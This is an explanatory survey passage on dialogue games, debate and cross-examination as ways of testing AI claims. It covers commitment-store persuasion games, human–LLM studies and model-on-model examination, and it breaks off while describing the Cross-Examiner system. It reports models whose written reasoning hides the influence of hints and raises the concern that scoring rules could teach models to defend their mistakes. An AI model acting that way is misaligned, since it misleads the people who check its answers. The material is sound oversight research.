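# Dialogue games and debate as ways to get defended reasons from AI systems

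## What dialogue games and debate ask of an AI system

Dialogue games and debate test a claim by making someone defend it. In a dialogue game, one party states a claim and answers another party's questions, under fixed rules about which moves each may make and what counts as winning. In a debate, two parties argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Both ideas are older than their use on AI. In the 1950s the logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz treated a formula as valid if its proponent could defend it against every possible challenge. In the 1980s computer scientists developed interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge.

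A language model can produce an argument that its user could not have written, such as a long derivation, an audit of a timetable, or a piece of code with an explanation of why it works. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start from this case in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and point out that the user cannot tell from reading such an argument whether to accept its conclusion. Checking every step may take more time or knowledge than the user has, and Irving and colleagues note that a flaw may be too subtle for a person to notice.

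### Plausible, faithful and defended reasons

Someone who asks a model for its reasons might want any of three things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished two of them, which researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it matches how the model reached its output.

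Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. If users make better decisions with an explanation, that does not show it is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the sensible-looking highlights go with the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

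Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions given to twelve reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the working mentioned the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The exact rates are uncertain, because Young also reports that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

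Even a faithful explanation would not settle whether the answer is right. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that a model can give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of the bad reasoning behind it.

Plausibility also does more direct harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, meant to be too hard for them, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. The five groups of 25 people differed only in what came with the answer.

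| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument mostly made people accept answers more often. Arguments on both sides gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that helped on both counts. By their own figures, the summary also helped on both, though by less. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error, which is weak evidence for hearing both sides.

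Other studies report better results for explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, participants who saw a model's explanation reached 72.5% accuracy, against 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and users often turned to the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Part of the difference is probably that people in these studies could check more of the reasoning. An LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to do so, and the fact-checkers had evidence to consult, while the exam problems left participants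 with little except the argument.

The third thing a user might want is a defended reason, one that has held up while somebody tried to break it. Dialogue games and debate aim only at this. Herrewijnen and colleagues take nearly the same view, recommending that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments rather than treat them as faithful accounts of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call their goal "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user judges a claim by checking its consequences or a supporting derivation, without looking inside the model. Where the reason came from does not matter. If a model guesses an answer and then constructs a valid derivation for it, the derivation still proves the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

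Defended reasons do not meet every need. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a court that uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may need to know what actually caused the prediction, and a well-defended argument for it would not provide that. A defended reason can also be false, since the objections it survived may have been weak.

### The terms

Authors in this field use many names for the same few roles. The *claimant* asserts a claim and defends it, and is also commonly called the prover, proponent or respondent. The *challenger* questions or attacks the claim, and is often called the verifier, opponent or examiner. The *judge* is the person or weaker model whose verdict ends the exchange. One party can hold two of these roles, as in a consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

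A *commitment* is a statement that a party has asserted or conceded and must then defend or openly withdraw. Some dialogue games keep a public record of commitments, so that a claimant cannot quietly drop an awkward one.

The *burden of proof* determines which party must establish its case and loses if it does not. It fixes the *default verdict*, which applies when the exchange ends with the question unsettled. In a criminal court, the prosecution bears the burden, so the defendant is acquitted if there is too little evidence.

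*Soundness* and *completeness* come from the theory of interactive proofs. A protocol is sound if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, for some small δ, whatever the claimant does. It is complete if it accepts an honestly defended true claim with probability at least 1 − γ, for some small γ. Each property is easy to get without the other. For example, a protocol that rejects every claim is perfectly sound but useless, because it also rejects the true ones.

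The chance that an accepted claim is true depends on the share of claims that are false, as well as on δ and γ. Suppose δ = 0.05, γ = 0.10, and 900 of 1,000 claims are false. A protocol that only just meets both bounds accepts about 45 of the false claims and 90 of the 100 true ones, so a third of the claims it accepts are false.

### One claim in both formats

Suppose someone asks a model for Python code that sorts a list. The model outputs `sorted(set(xs))`, with the claim that for any list `xs` this returns the items in order with nothing lost, and the explanation that `set` gathers the items and `sorted` arranges them. The claim is false because a Python set keeps only one copy of each item, so `[2, 1, 2]` becomes `[1, 2]` instead of `[1, 2, 2]`. Yet the explanation sounds right, and it may even be faithful to how the model arrived at the code.

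In a dialogue game the model is the claimant, and the challenger can be a person with no more than a vague suspicion. She asks what the code returns when an item occurs more than once. The rules oblige the claimant to respond, and no response leaves the claim as it was:

- If the claimant answers that only one copy remains, it has conceded that something gets lost, and it must withdraw either the concession or the claim.
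- If it answers that both copies remain, it has taken on a second commitment, which anyone can test by running the code on `[2, 1, 2]`.
- If it retreats to lists without repeated items, it has given up the original claim for a weaker one.
- If it does not answer, it loses.

The challenger has to think of asking about repeated items, because questions about negative numbers or the empty list would all get correct answers. She does not have to assert that the code is wrong or work out the counterexample before she asks.

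In a debate, a second model takes the opposite side and argues that the code fails. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, both systems see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making statements, and a judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the second model does well by exposing whatever the first left out. Merely asserting that the code fails would give the judge no evidence, so the second model has to name an input on which it fails, `[2, 1, 2]`. The judge needs little knowledge of Python to check this, because running the line on that list shows that three items have become two.

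The first model might still reply that "nothing lost" only meant that no distinct value disappears, which would shift the argument from the code to the wording. Zhang and colleagues prevent this in their protocol by keeping the statement fixed throughout, so a revised answer starts a new review.

The two formats differ in who does the hard work. In the dialogue game, a well-aimed question is enough, but the challenger has to think of it, and the challenger may be the same user who could not check the code. In debate, a second AI system does the search, which it may be far better at, and the judge has one concrete list to examine. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. This is true for the sorting code, where one list of three numbers refutes a claim about all lists. Whether it is true elsewhere is an empirical question,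 as they say.

### When nobody finds the input

Now suppose time runs out before anyone thinks of repeated items. In the dialogue game, the challenger has asked about the empty list, negative numbers and a list already in order, and the code handled all three. In the debate, the second model has insisted that something must be wrong without naming any input. Neither transcript contains a refutation or a proof. The three good results are only weak evidence that the code handles every possible list.

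With the same evidence, the verdict now depends only on the default, which is set by who bears the burden of proof. If the claimant bears it, the protocol rejects the claim, and the user doesn't get the faulty code. If the challenger bears it, the protocol accepts the claim, and the user gets code that silently deletes data.

Rejecting by default can also lead to errors. If the code were `sorted(xs)`, which does exactly what the model claims, the same three questions would leave the same gap, and rejecting by default would throw out correct code. The choice of default is therefore a choice between risking accepting wrong code and risking rejecting correct code, and which error does more harm depends on what the code is for.

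Zhang and colleagues choose to reject the claim when the rounds run out, by which they mean that it was "not accepted, not shown to be false." A protocol could instead abstain and report that the question is open, but this leaves the default to the user, who must still decide whether to run the code. The five-step debate has no rule for this situation. Its judge must name a winner, so if neither side has settled the matter, the judge's own leaning will serve as an unwritten default.

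More testing does not obviously help. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. For the sorting code, that chance depends on how the tester picks the lists. Three whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000 include a repeat about 0.3% of the time, so the faulty code has about a 74% chance of passing 100 such tests in a row. If the tester draws from 1 to 3 instead, a single test exposes the fault 78% of the time. A tester who does not already suspect repeats has no reason to prefer the second method and cannot tell how much evidence a pass under the first provides. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that dialogue may help with questions about how a program behaves on every input without providing the guarantees they prove.

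### Four questions for any protocol

Two protocols can share most of their rules and still treat the sorting code in opposite ways. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. Who claims? It may be one system, or two with opposing answers. With two, each has a position to defend, and discrediting one answer does not by itself establish the other.
2. Who challenges? A person, a weaker model and an equally strong rival will find different flaws. It also matters whether the challenger only asks questions or must assert something and back it up.
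3. Who loses if the exchange settles nothing? Some protocols answer this in their rules, and others leave it to the judge.
4. What did the researchers show? A theorem holds only under its assumptions, and an experiment covers only the people, models and tasks in it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prove a bound on accepting false claims that takes the reliability of the human's checking as given. In their simulations a second language model stood in for the human, so how reliably people would carry out the checks remains unmeasured.

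## Persuasion dialogue with recorded commitments

The question about repeated items trapped the claimant only because it was still bound by its earlier statements. Formal dialogue games make this a rule. Each party has a commitment store, a public list of its commitments, and the rules specify how each move changes the lists.

### Origins

Medieval logicians played a game of this kind called *obligationes*. An opponent put forward a statement, the positum, and the respondent had to answer further questions without contradicting it. Often both knew the positum was false. A respondent who did well showed that he could stay consistent, but his success was no evidence for the positum.

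Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogical logic gives each logical word its own rules of attack and defence. For example, the opponent chooses which half of "A and B" the proponent must defend, but the proponent chooses which half of "A or B" to defend. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) distinguishes this from persuasion. Dialogical logic determines whether a proposition follows from others given in advance, whereas people trying to persuade each other bring up new reasons, and what they agree on changes as they argue.

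According to Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), the modern study of such games probably began with Charles Hamblin's work of 1970 and 1971. Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store. Later systems differ in how easily a party becomes committed. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, silence counts as consent, so a claim commits both speaker and hearer until the hearer challenges it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) defines persuasion dialogue as aiming to resolve a conflict between points of view, unlike negotiation, inquiry and other types. In their system, speakers must defend what they assert if challenged, but not what they concede.

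### Prakken's framework

Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, put these systems into a common framework. It has a topic language, which contains the statements the parties can argue about and their negations, and a communication language, which contains the moves they can make. A logic determines what counts as an argument and when one argument defeats another. An attacker can argue for the opposite conclusion, deny a premise, or argue that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case.

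The 2005 version has five moves. In the table, p and q stand for any statements.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | why p | concede p | adds p |
| why p | p since q | retract p | none |
| p since q | why q, or an argument that defeats this one | concede q, or concede p if this was a counterargument | adds p and q |
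| concede p | none | none | adds p |
| retract p | none | none | removes p |

The 2006 version also lets a party ask for the other's opinion on a statement, and answer a claim by claiming the opposite.

The claimant makes the first move. Every later move must reply to a particular move by the other party, though not necessarily the latest one, so a party can leave an attack unanswered for a while or go back and try a different answer. Neither party may give the same reply to the same move twice or take back a surrender. Within these rules, the most liberal version lets either party speak at any time once the challenger has made a first reply.

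Philosophers usually ended such games when the challenger conceded the main claim or the claimant retracted it. Prakken points out that a player can then avoid losing by never giving in, until the other gets tired and agrees to stop. He therefore adds a rule for who is ahead at any moment. Every claim, challenge and argument is either *in* or *out*:

- A move is in if the other party has surrendered to it.
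- A move is also in if every attack on it is out, which includes the case where nobody has attacked it.
- Otherwise the move is out.

The claimant is ahead while the opening claim is in; otherwise the challenger is. To work out whether it is in, one starts with the moves that nobody has attacked and works backwards. A player who concedes one premise has not conceded the whole argument, since another premise may still be wrong.

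### The sorting code, move by move

The model's claim about `sorted(set(xs))` and its explanation can now go into the game. The dialogue below uses five statements:

- **C**: for any list, the code returns every item in order.
- **G**: `set(xs)` keeps every item of the list.
- **S**: `sorted` puts whatever it receives in order and drops nothing.
- **V**: every value that occurs in the list occurs in `set(xs)`.
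- **R**: on `[2, 1, 2]` the code returns `[1, 2]`.

| Move | Claimant's store | Challenger's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claimant: claim C | C | empty | Claimant |
| 2. Challenger: why C | C | empty | Challenger |
| 3. Claimant: C since G and S | C, G, S | empty | Claimant |
| 4. Challenger: concede S | C, G, S | S | Claimant |
| 5. Challenger: why G | C, G, S | S | Challenger |
| 6. Claimant: G since V | C, G, S, V | S | Claimant |
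| 7. Challenger: not C since R | C, G, S, V | S, R, not C | Challenger |
| 8. Claimant: retract C | G, S, V | S, R, not C | Challenger |

The explanation goes wrong at move 6. V is true and sounds much like G, but it does not support G. The challenger could have said this, but she instead replies to the argument in move 3 with a counterexample. Nobody has attacked the counterexample, so it is in, and the argument in move 3 is out. That argument was the only answer to the challenge in move 2, so the challenge is in again and the opening claim is out.

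The lead changes five times in eight moves. If time had run out after move 5, the challenger would have been ahead, having asserted only that `sorted` works. After move 6, the claimant would have been ahead with a false claim. If nothing is settled, then, the party that owes the next reply loses. Prakken calls this obligation to reply a burden to attack. It shifts between the parties, whereas the defaults discussed earlier stayed with one party throughout.

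This makes the stopping point very important. A challenger can nearly always ask "why" about the newest premise, and Prakken notes that a filibustering player could keep doing so. Mackenzie's rules stop the claimant from answering in a circle, but they don't stop the challenger from questioning each new premise. Under a time limit, the party who speaks last has an advantage unrelated to the code. Anyone who used this rule to accept or reject a model's answers would need to decide when the exchange ends and who gets the last turn.

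A user can also misread the final store, because retracting C removes only C. G, which is false, stays on the claimant's list, and G and S together still imply C. The claimant could go back to move 5 and retract G as well, but no rule requires it to. A user who took the remaining statements as the part of the explanation that survived would end up with the same mistake that broke the code.

### Commitments that are consistent and false

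After move 6 the claimant has four commitments that do not contradict each other, but two of them are false. The main objection to relying on commitment stores is that commitments can be consistent without being true, as *obligationes* showed long ago. The stores also do not show what a party believes. Prakken gives the example of an accused man who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty.

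Prakken's theorems do not remove the problem, though he describes some of them as soundness results. Unlike soundness in interactive proofs, soundness here means only that if the claimant wins, the information the parties have agreed on justifies the claim under the logic. He calls the converse fairness. Neither property concerns whether the agreed information is true, and both hold only if the parties play perfectly. For example, premises from two different arguments might together yield a counterargument that nobody thinks of making. The claimant would then be ahead even though the agreed information does not justify the claim.

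One reply is that the game requires more than consistency, because the challenger can question any premise, as she did with G, and the claimant must then give a reason for it or withdraw it. This helps only to the extent that she questions the right premises, and every chain of reasons ends at a premise she doesn't question.

Another reply is that false commitments become harder to maintain as they accumulate, because each answer may contradict a later one and a questioner can deliberately search for contradictions. But a claimant that has made one coherent mistake, as here, can answer many questions without contradicting itself.

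The best reply to this objection is to bring in facts from outside the dialogue. Prakken's 2006 framework includes a context, a body of knowledge that neither party may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case. If the context for the sorting code included the documented fact that a `set` has no duplicate elements, G would contradict something the claimant had to accept. Prakken keeps the context fixed throughout a dialogue, so the result of running the code during the dialogue would have to enter as an argument, as R did. Designers could relax this rule for claims about code, where running a line is quick and settles the point. For a claim about history or policy, there may be little to put in the context, so most of the objection still applies.

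### Whether the rules punish honest correction

The claimant loses by retracting C, although retracting is the honest thing to do. Training or scoring a model on such games might teach it to defend its mistakes.

How serious this problem is depends on the rule for winning. If a party can lose only by conceding or retracting, it always does better by refusing to do either. Under the in-or-out rule, the claimant is already behind after move 7, and retracting does not put it further behind. It could instead ask "why R", which would put it ahead until the challenger replied that she had run the code. Someone who wanted honest corrections would therefore have to give the challenger time for that reply.

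The ban on taking back a surrender is harder to defend. Suppose the challenger had carelessly conceded G as well as S. She could still produce her counterexample, but her commitments would then be inconsistent, because G and S imply C. She couldn't fix this, because a party can retract only in reply to a challenge, and nobody can challenge a concession. The ban prevents parties from conceding and revoking at will, which would let them avoid ever settling anything, but it treats someone who notices a mistake the same way as someone trying to escape a commitment.

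The claimant also cannot switch to the weaker claim that the code works for lists without repeats. In the 2005 version, only the opening move can be a claim, so making the weaker claim requires a new dialogue, as it would in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. This restriction seems acceptable because it keeps the topic fixed.

### Language models in the game

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) reports on PERSUASIO, a platform that runs a version of Prakken's 2006 game. The researchers used three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all from 2024 or 2025 and well behind current ones. Each model played in three set-ups: alone, as a team of sub-agents that proposed and selected moves, and as a team that could also retrieve examples of political arguments. Thirteen computer-science undergraduates from the University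 of Liverpool also played, without knowing whether their opponents were human.

The 192 dialogues, of which 144 were between models, were all about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. One party took a left-wing position and the other a right-wing one. Each made an opening claim, so both had something to defend. They could write up to five sentences a turn. A model classified each sentence as one of six moves and updated the commitment stores.

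A player won if the opponent conceded the player's opening claim or retracted their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person was playing, the game was a draw. Robinson and colleagues used the results to estimate the strength of each of the 22 players, and called the resulting order the logical ranking. For a second ranking, 3,234 people recruited online read pairs of four-turn excerpts and judged which speaker argued more persuasively.

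| Player | Place with readers | Place in the logical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

Readers ranked the nine model set-ups in the first nine places. A student came first in the logical ranking, and students hold five of the top ten places in the published list, though the number given in the text is six. The two rankings place players in opposite order in 88 of the 231 possible pairs. For two unrelated rankings of this size, the expected number is about 115, give or take 18, so readers' opinions were at best a weak guide to who won.

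Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are rhetorically polished but weaker at formal argument. The evidence for that weakness is thin, because a model lost only when it judged that it had itself conceded or retracted. The logical ranking therefore measures reluctance to give in at least as much as the quality of the arguments. They acknowledge that some models may concede too readily and others hardly at all. The prompt for the team set-ups also described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A model that acknowledged a good objection would have dropped in the ranking, as critics of penalties for retraction would expect. Prakken's in-or-out rule, which PERSUASIO does not use, would at least have shown who was ahead in the drawn games.

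The numbers are also small. Each student took part in about six dialogues, and Mistral Medium alone, second in the logical ranking, never played a person. Readers saw only four turns at a time, while the logical ranking reflects whole dialogues, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Robinson and colleagues do not report how many games ended in a win or a draw, or how often players broke the rules. They did test how well the models recognised moves in 60 hand-labelled sentences. The models chose the right move about two times in three and often confused "why" with a neutral question. The commitment stores depend on these labels. If a model mislabels a supporting reason, the store no longer shows what the speaker is committed to, and the fixed rules are applied to wrong data. Prakken's framework assumes that everyone knows which move a speaker has made, but identifying moves in free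 text from language models was a substantial source of error.

### A model that challenges a person

The Elenchus system (Allen, 2026) reverses the usual roles by making a human expert the claimant and a language model the challenger. It is meant to help experts turn what they know into a knowledge base that a computer can reason with.

The expert's position consists of two lists, one of statements the expert is committed to and one of statements the expert denies. The model looks for tensions, meaning combinations of entries that it thinks nobody can hold together. The expert can respond to a tension in three ways:

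- retract one of the entries,
- refine an entry so that the conflict disappears, or
- contest the tension and keep everything as it is.

When the expert retracts or refines an entry, the system records that the expert has accepted an implication, such as that someone who asserts p cannot deny q. These accepted implications form the core of the knowledge base. If the expert disputes a tension, the system drops it.

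Nobody wins or loses, and unresolved tensions stay open. The expert can therefore make corrections without penalty, which answers the complaint about retraction better than any change to the scoring could. This works because the two parties are not competing. The model is instructed to strengthen the expert's position, whereas a challenger in a persuasion dialogue tries to defeat it.

Allen tried the system on a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the PROV specifications. The model took ten initial commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. One challenge was how an entity, which the text defines as a thing with fixed aspects, could ever change. The session ended with 19 commitments, nine accepted implications and no open tensions. Six of the seven challenges matched problems that other researchers had identified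 while reconstructing PROV's design from 8,820 emails, 666 issues and 152 teleconferences.

The expert retracted one statement, that PROV-O's term for derivation was enough to identify the same entity in different contexts. The model's challenges showed that two other terms have logical properties that derivation lacks. The expert then remembered that another document had extended this part of the standard, and replaced the statement. The retracted statement is not in the finished knowledge base, but the dialogue history keeps it, so a reader can see the change and what prompted it.

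This is one session with one expert, and Allen calls it illustrative. He also says it tested whether the system could organise what the expert knew, not whether it could find problems new to the expert. The match with the documented problems may overstate what the model can find, because the PROV discussions are public and the model may have learned about them in training.

The expert's authority lets them reject a false tension raised by the model and lose only a turn. But an expert who is confidently wrong can dismiss a correct challenge just as easily, and the mistaken statement stays in the knowledge base. Tensions that the model misses are also a problem, as Allen acknowledges, because neither party has any sign that they exist. The sorting code's author could finish the session with G unchanged if the model never asked about repeats, or if the author dismissed the question.

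### Agents that must name their grounds

Some medical question-answering systems have several models discuss a question and then vote, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is reliable. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, asked whether models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In their example, three agents all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each attributes its effect to a different mechanism. The mechanisms exclude one another, so at least two of the agents are wrong about why the drug works.

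In what Wang and Yang call debates, three agents answer separately, read each other's answers, and answer again. The agents do not have opposing sides to defend, and there is no judge. The researchers split each agent's reasoning into steps and paired every step with the closest step from another agent that had chosen the same answer. One program flagged contradictions, and another scored how similar the remaining steps were in meaning. The researchers combined the results into an alignment score from 0 to 1.

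Their Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the instructions. Each step must contain a claim (a single statement that could turn out false) and a ground (a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim). In the second round, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and an agent that disagrees must give a ground. An agent may change its answer only if another agent offers a more compelling ground or it finds a factual error in its own reasoning. This rule is more sensible than a ban on retraction, because it allows any correction the agent has a reason for and discourages switching just to join the majority.

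With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, on about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, the discussions changed the agents' reasoning as follows.

| Benchmark and protocol | Contradictions, before and after | Similarity of reasons, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, free discussion | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedQA, grounded | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, free discussion | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |
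| MedThink-Bench, grounded | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.836 → 0.914 |

After free discussion, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasons were less aligned. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The drop in contradictions is doubtful, because they could compare reasons only when at least two agents gave the same answer. On MedQA, the share of questions where no two agents agreed rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after free discussion. If each of these questions counted as a full contradiction, the contradiction rate would be 18.2% instead of 3.5%. Compared with agents that never talked to each other, the loss of alignment was negligible on MedQA, small on MedThink-Bench with Qwen, and large on MedThink-Bench with Llama 3.3 70B.

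The benefit of the grounded protocol is much clearer. Compared with free discussion, it raised the alignment score by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 on 100 MedThink-Bench questions with Llama.

Part of this gain may come from repeated wording, since an agent responding to another agent's claim will tend to repeat its terms, which raises the similarity score. When Wang and Yang removed the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the transcripts, the effect shrank by only 6 to 10%, but the repeated medical terms remained. Better evidence comes from MedThink-Bench, where experts had listed the points a good answer should cover. Free discussion reduced the agents' coverage of this list by 8.6 percentage points, and the grounded protocol recovered 5.4 of those percentage points.

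The format also made some conflicts visible. For each protocol, Wang and Yang examined the 50 least aligned cases among those the agents had answered correctly. On MedQA, agents cited conflicting facts in 2 of these cases after free discussion and in 12 under the grounded protocol. On MedThink-Bench, the number rose from 1 to 15. They think vaguer prose had hidden such conflicts. If so, a claim with a named ground gives a challenger something definite to attack, as G did in the sorting dialogue.

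The grounded protocol did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with Qwen on both benchmarks and 6 points lower with Llama, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Wang and Yang do not claim an improvement in accuracy, since their score measures whether reasons agree, not whether they are correct. If three agents all believed G, they would get a high score for agreeing that the sorting code works.

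## Cross-examination for contradictions

Under cross-examination, the challenger bears the burden of proof, because a claim stands unless the challenger draws out an answer that conflicts with it. In the sorting dialogue, by contrast, just asking "why" was enough to put the claimant in a losing position. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses because if a witness gives two incompatible accounts, at least one must be partly false. The challenger may be able to notice the conflict without knowing the facts, which makes the method attractive to a user who cannot check a model's claim directly.

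### One model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one language model, the examinee, state a fact, and another, the examiner, question it. GPT-3 examined GPT-3, ChatGPT examined ChatGPT, and ChatGPT examined the smaller LLaMA-7B. An examination had three stages:

1. The examiner received the claim and wrote some opening questions, which the examinee answered one at a time.
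2. The examiner read the answers and asked follow-up questions until it had no more, or until it reached a limit of five turns.
3. The examiner declared the claim "correct" or "incorrect".

In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

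The examiner carried only part of the burden of proof. Cohen and colleagues instructed GPT-3 to prove the claim wrong, but they instructed ChatGPT to verify it and to keep asking questions until it was sure. In 9 to 15% of examinations the examiner gave neither verdict, and they counted these as rejections, so some claims failed without the examiner finding a contradiction.

The claims were answers that the models gave from memory to 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. Cohen and colleagues measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table gives results for GPT-3 when it examined its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least twice. The last column is calculated from the other three.

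| Questions | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | Accepted claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20% | 80.7% | 77.9% | 6% |
| TriviaQA | 26% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 22% |
| PopQA | 56% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 31% |

Simpler methods did worse than cross-examination. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18 to 23% of its false claims. Showing it examples of when to answer "Don't know" caught 38 to 58%. Rejecting claims to which the model had assigned a low probability caught 70 to 86%, but 39 to 61% of the rejected claims were true.

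Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, because without them the combined score for precision and recall on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3. However, most of the improvement seems to have come from examining the claim more than once. The 78.0 comes from three examinations and a vote, while a single examination scored 68.5 with follow-ups and 68.3 without. The three examinations differed only in their follow-up questions, so removing those questions also removed the benefit of voting. In single examinations of GPT-3 and LLaMA, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points.

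### False claims that fit together

To see where the method failed, Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half of which had ended in the wrong verdict. The examinee had given other false answers during questioning in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught one. They suggest that the model may have stored many false claims that agree with one another, leaving the examiner no contradiction to find.

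In one example, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six corners and eight faces. Under questioning, it repeated the claim and added that three edges meet at each corner. The correct number is four, but the two mistakes are consistent with each other. Eight corners with three edges each give 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges, which is the right total, so asking about edges would not expose the error. If the examiner instead asked about faces and got the correct answer, eight, it would need Euler's formula to find the contradiction. For a solid of this kind, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, but here 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so at least one of the examinee's answers must be wrong.

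In a further test that fits this explanation, Cohen and colleagues asked the models to make up false answers and then examined those answers. With three examinations and a vote, GPT-3 rejected 88 to 98.5% of the invented answers on three of the four collections, compared with 71 to 77% of its ordinary mistakes. On LAMA, the two rates were about the same. An answer invented on request is likely to conflict with the model's other answers, whereas an ordinary mistake may be consistent with them.

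A contradiction can also mislead the examiner. It shows that at least one of the examinee's statements is false, but the original claim may still be true. In about 45% of the cases where the examiner wrongly rejected a true claim, the examinee had given a false answer to another question.

Cohen and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later work gives some reason to think consistent mistakes will persist. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times, once for the most likely answer and 15 times with some randomness. They called a mistake self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine models of different sizes, self-consistent mistakes were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other mistakes were far less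 common.

Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting mistakes, scoring each by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A method that measures how much repeated answers differ scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary mistakes and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop was inevitable, because they had selected the self-consistent mistakes for being the same every time. But asking the model to judge its own answer also worked less well on self-consistent mistakes, with scores of 0.53 to 0.75.

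None of these methods was a cross-examination, which can ask about the consequences of a claim as well as the claim itself. The results apply most directly to questions that only rephrase the claim, which appeared in about 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read. Such questions probably won't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Questions about what else must be true if the claim is true are more likely to expose it, and they appeared in 70% of GPT-3's correct detections and 87.5% of ChatGPT's.

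Using a different model as the examiner should also help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent mistakes. A different examiner would often have the right answer to compare with the examinee's, but it would then be relying on its own knowledge as well as on contradictions.

### Questions taken from an explanation

An examiner that writes its own questions may ask poor ones. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, tried to derive questions from the explanation a model gives for its answer. Their system works as follows:

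1. It breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sikh person, was, giving information".
2. It looks for patterns among these statements. Its first choice is a chain, where the object of one statement is the subject of another. It also looks for two statements about the same possible answer, and then for single statements that mention one.
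3. A language model turns the best patterns into yes/no questions, and the system records the answer that would agree with the explanation.
4. The system puts the questions to the original model and counts any answer that differs from the expected one as an inconsistency.

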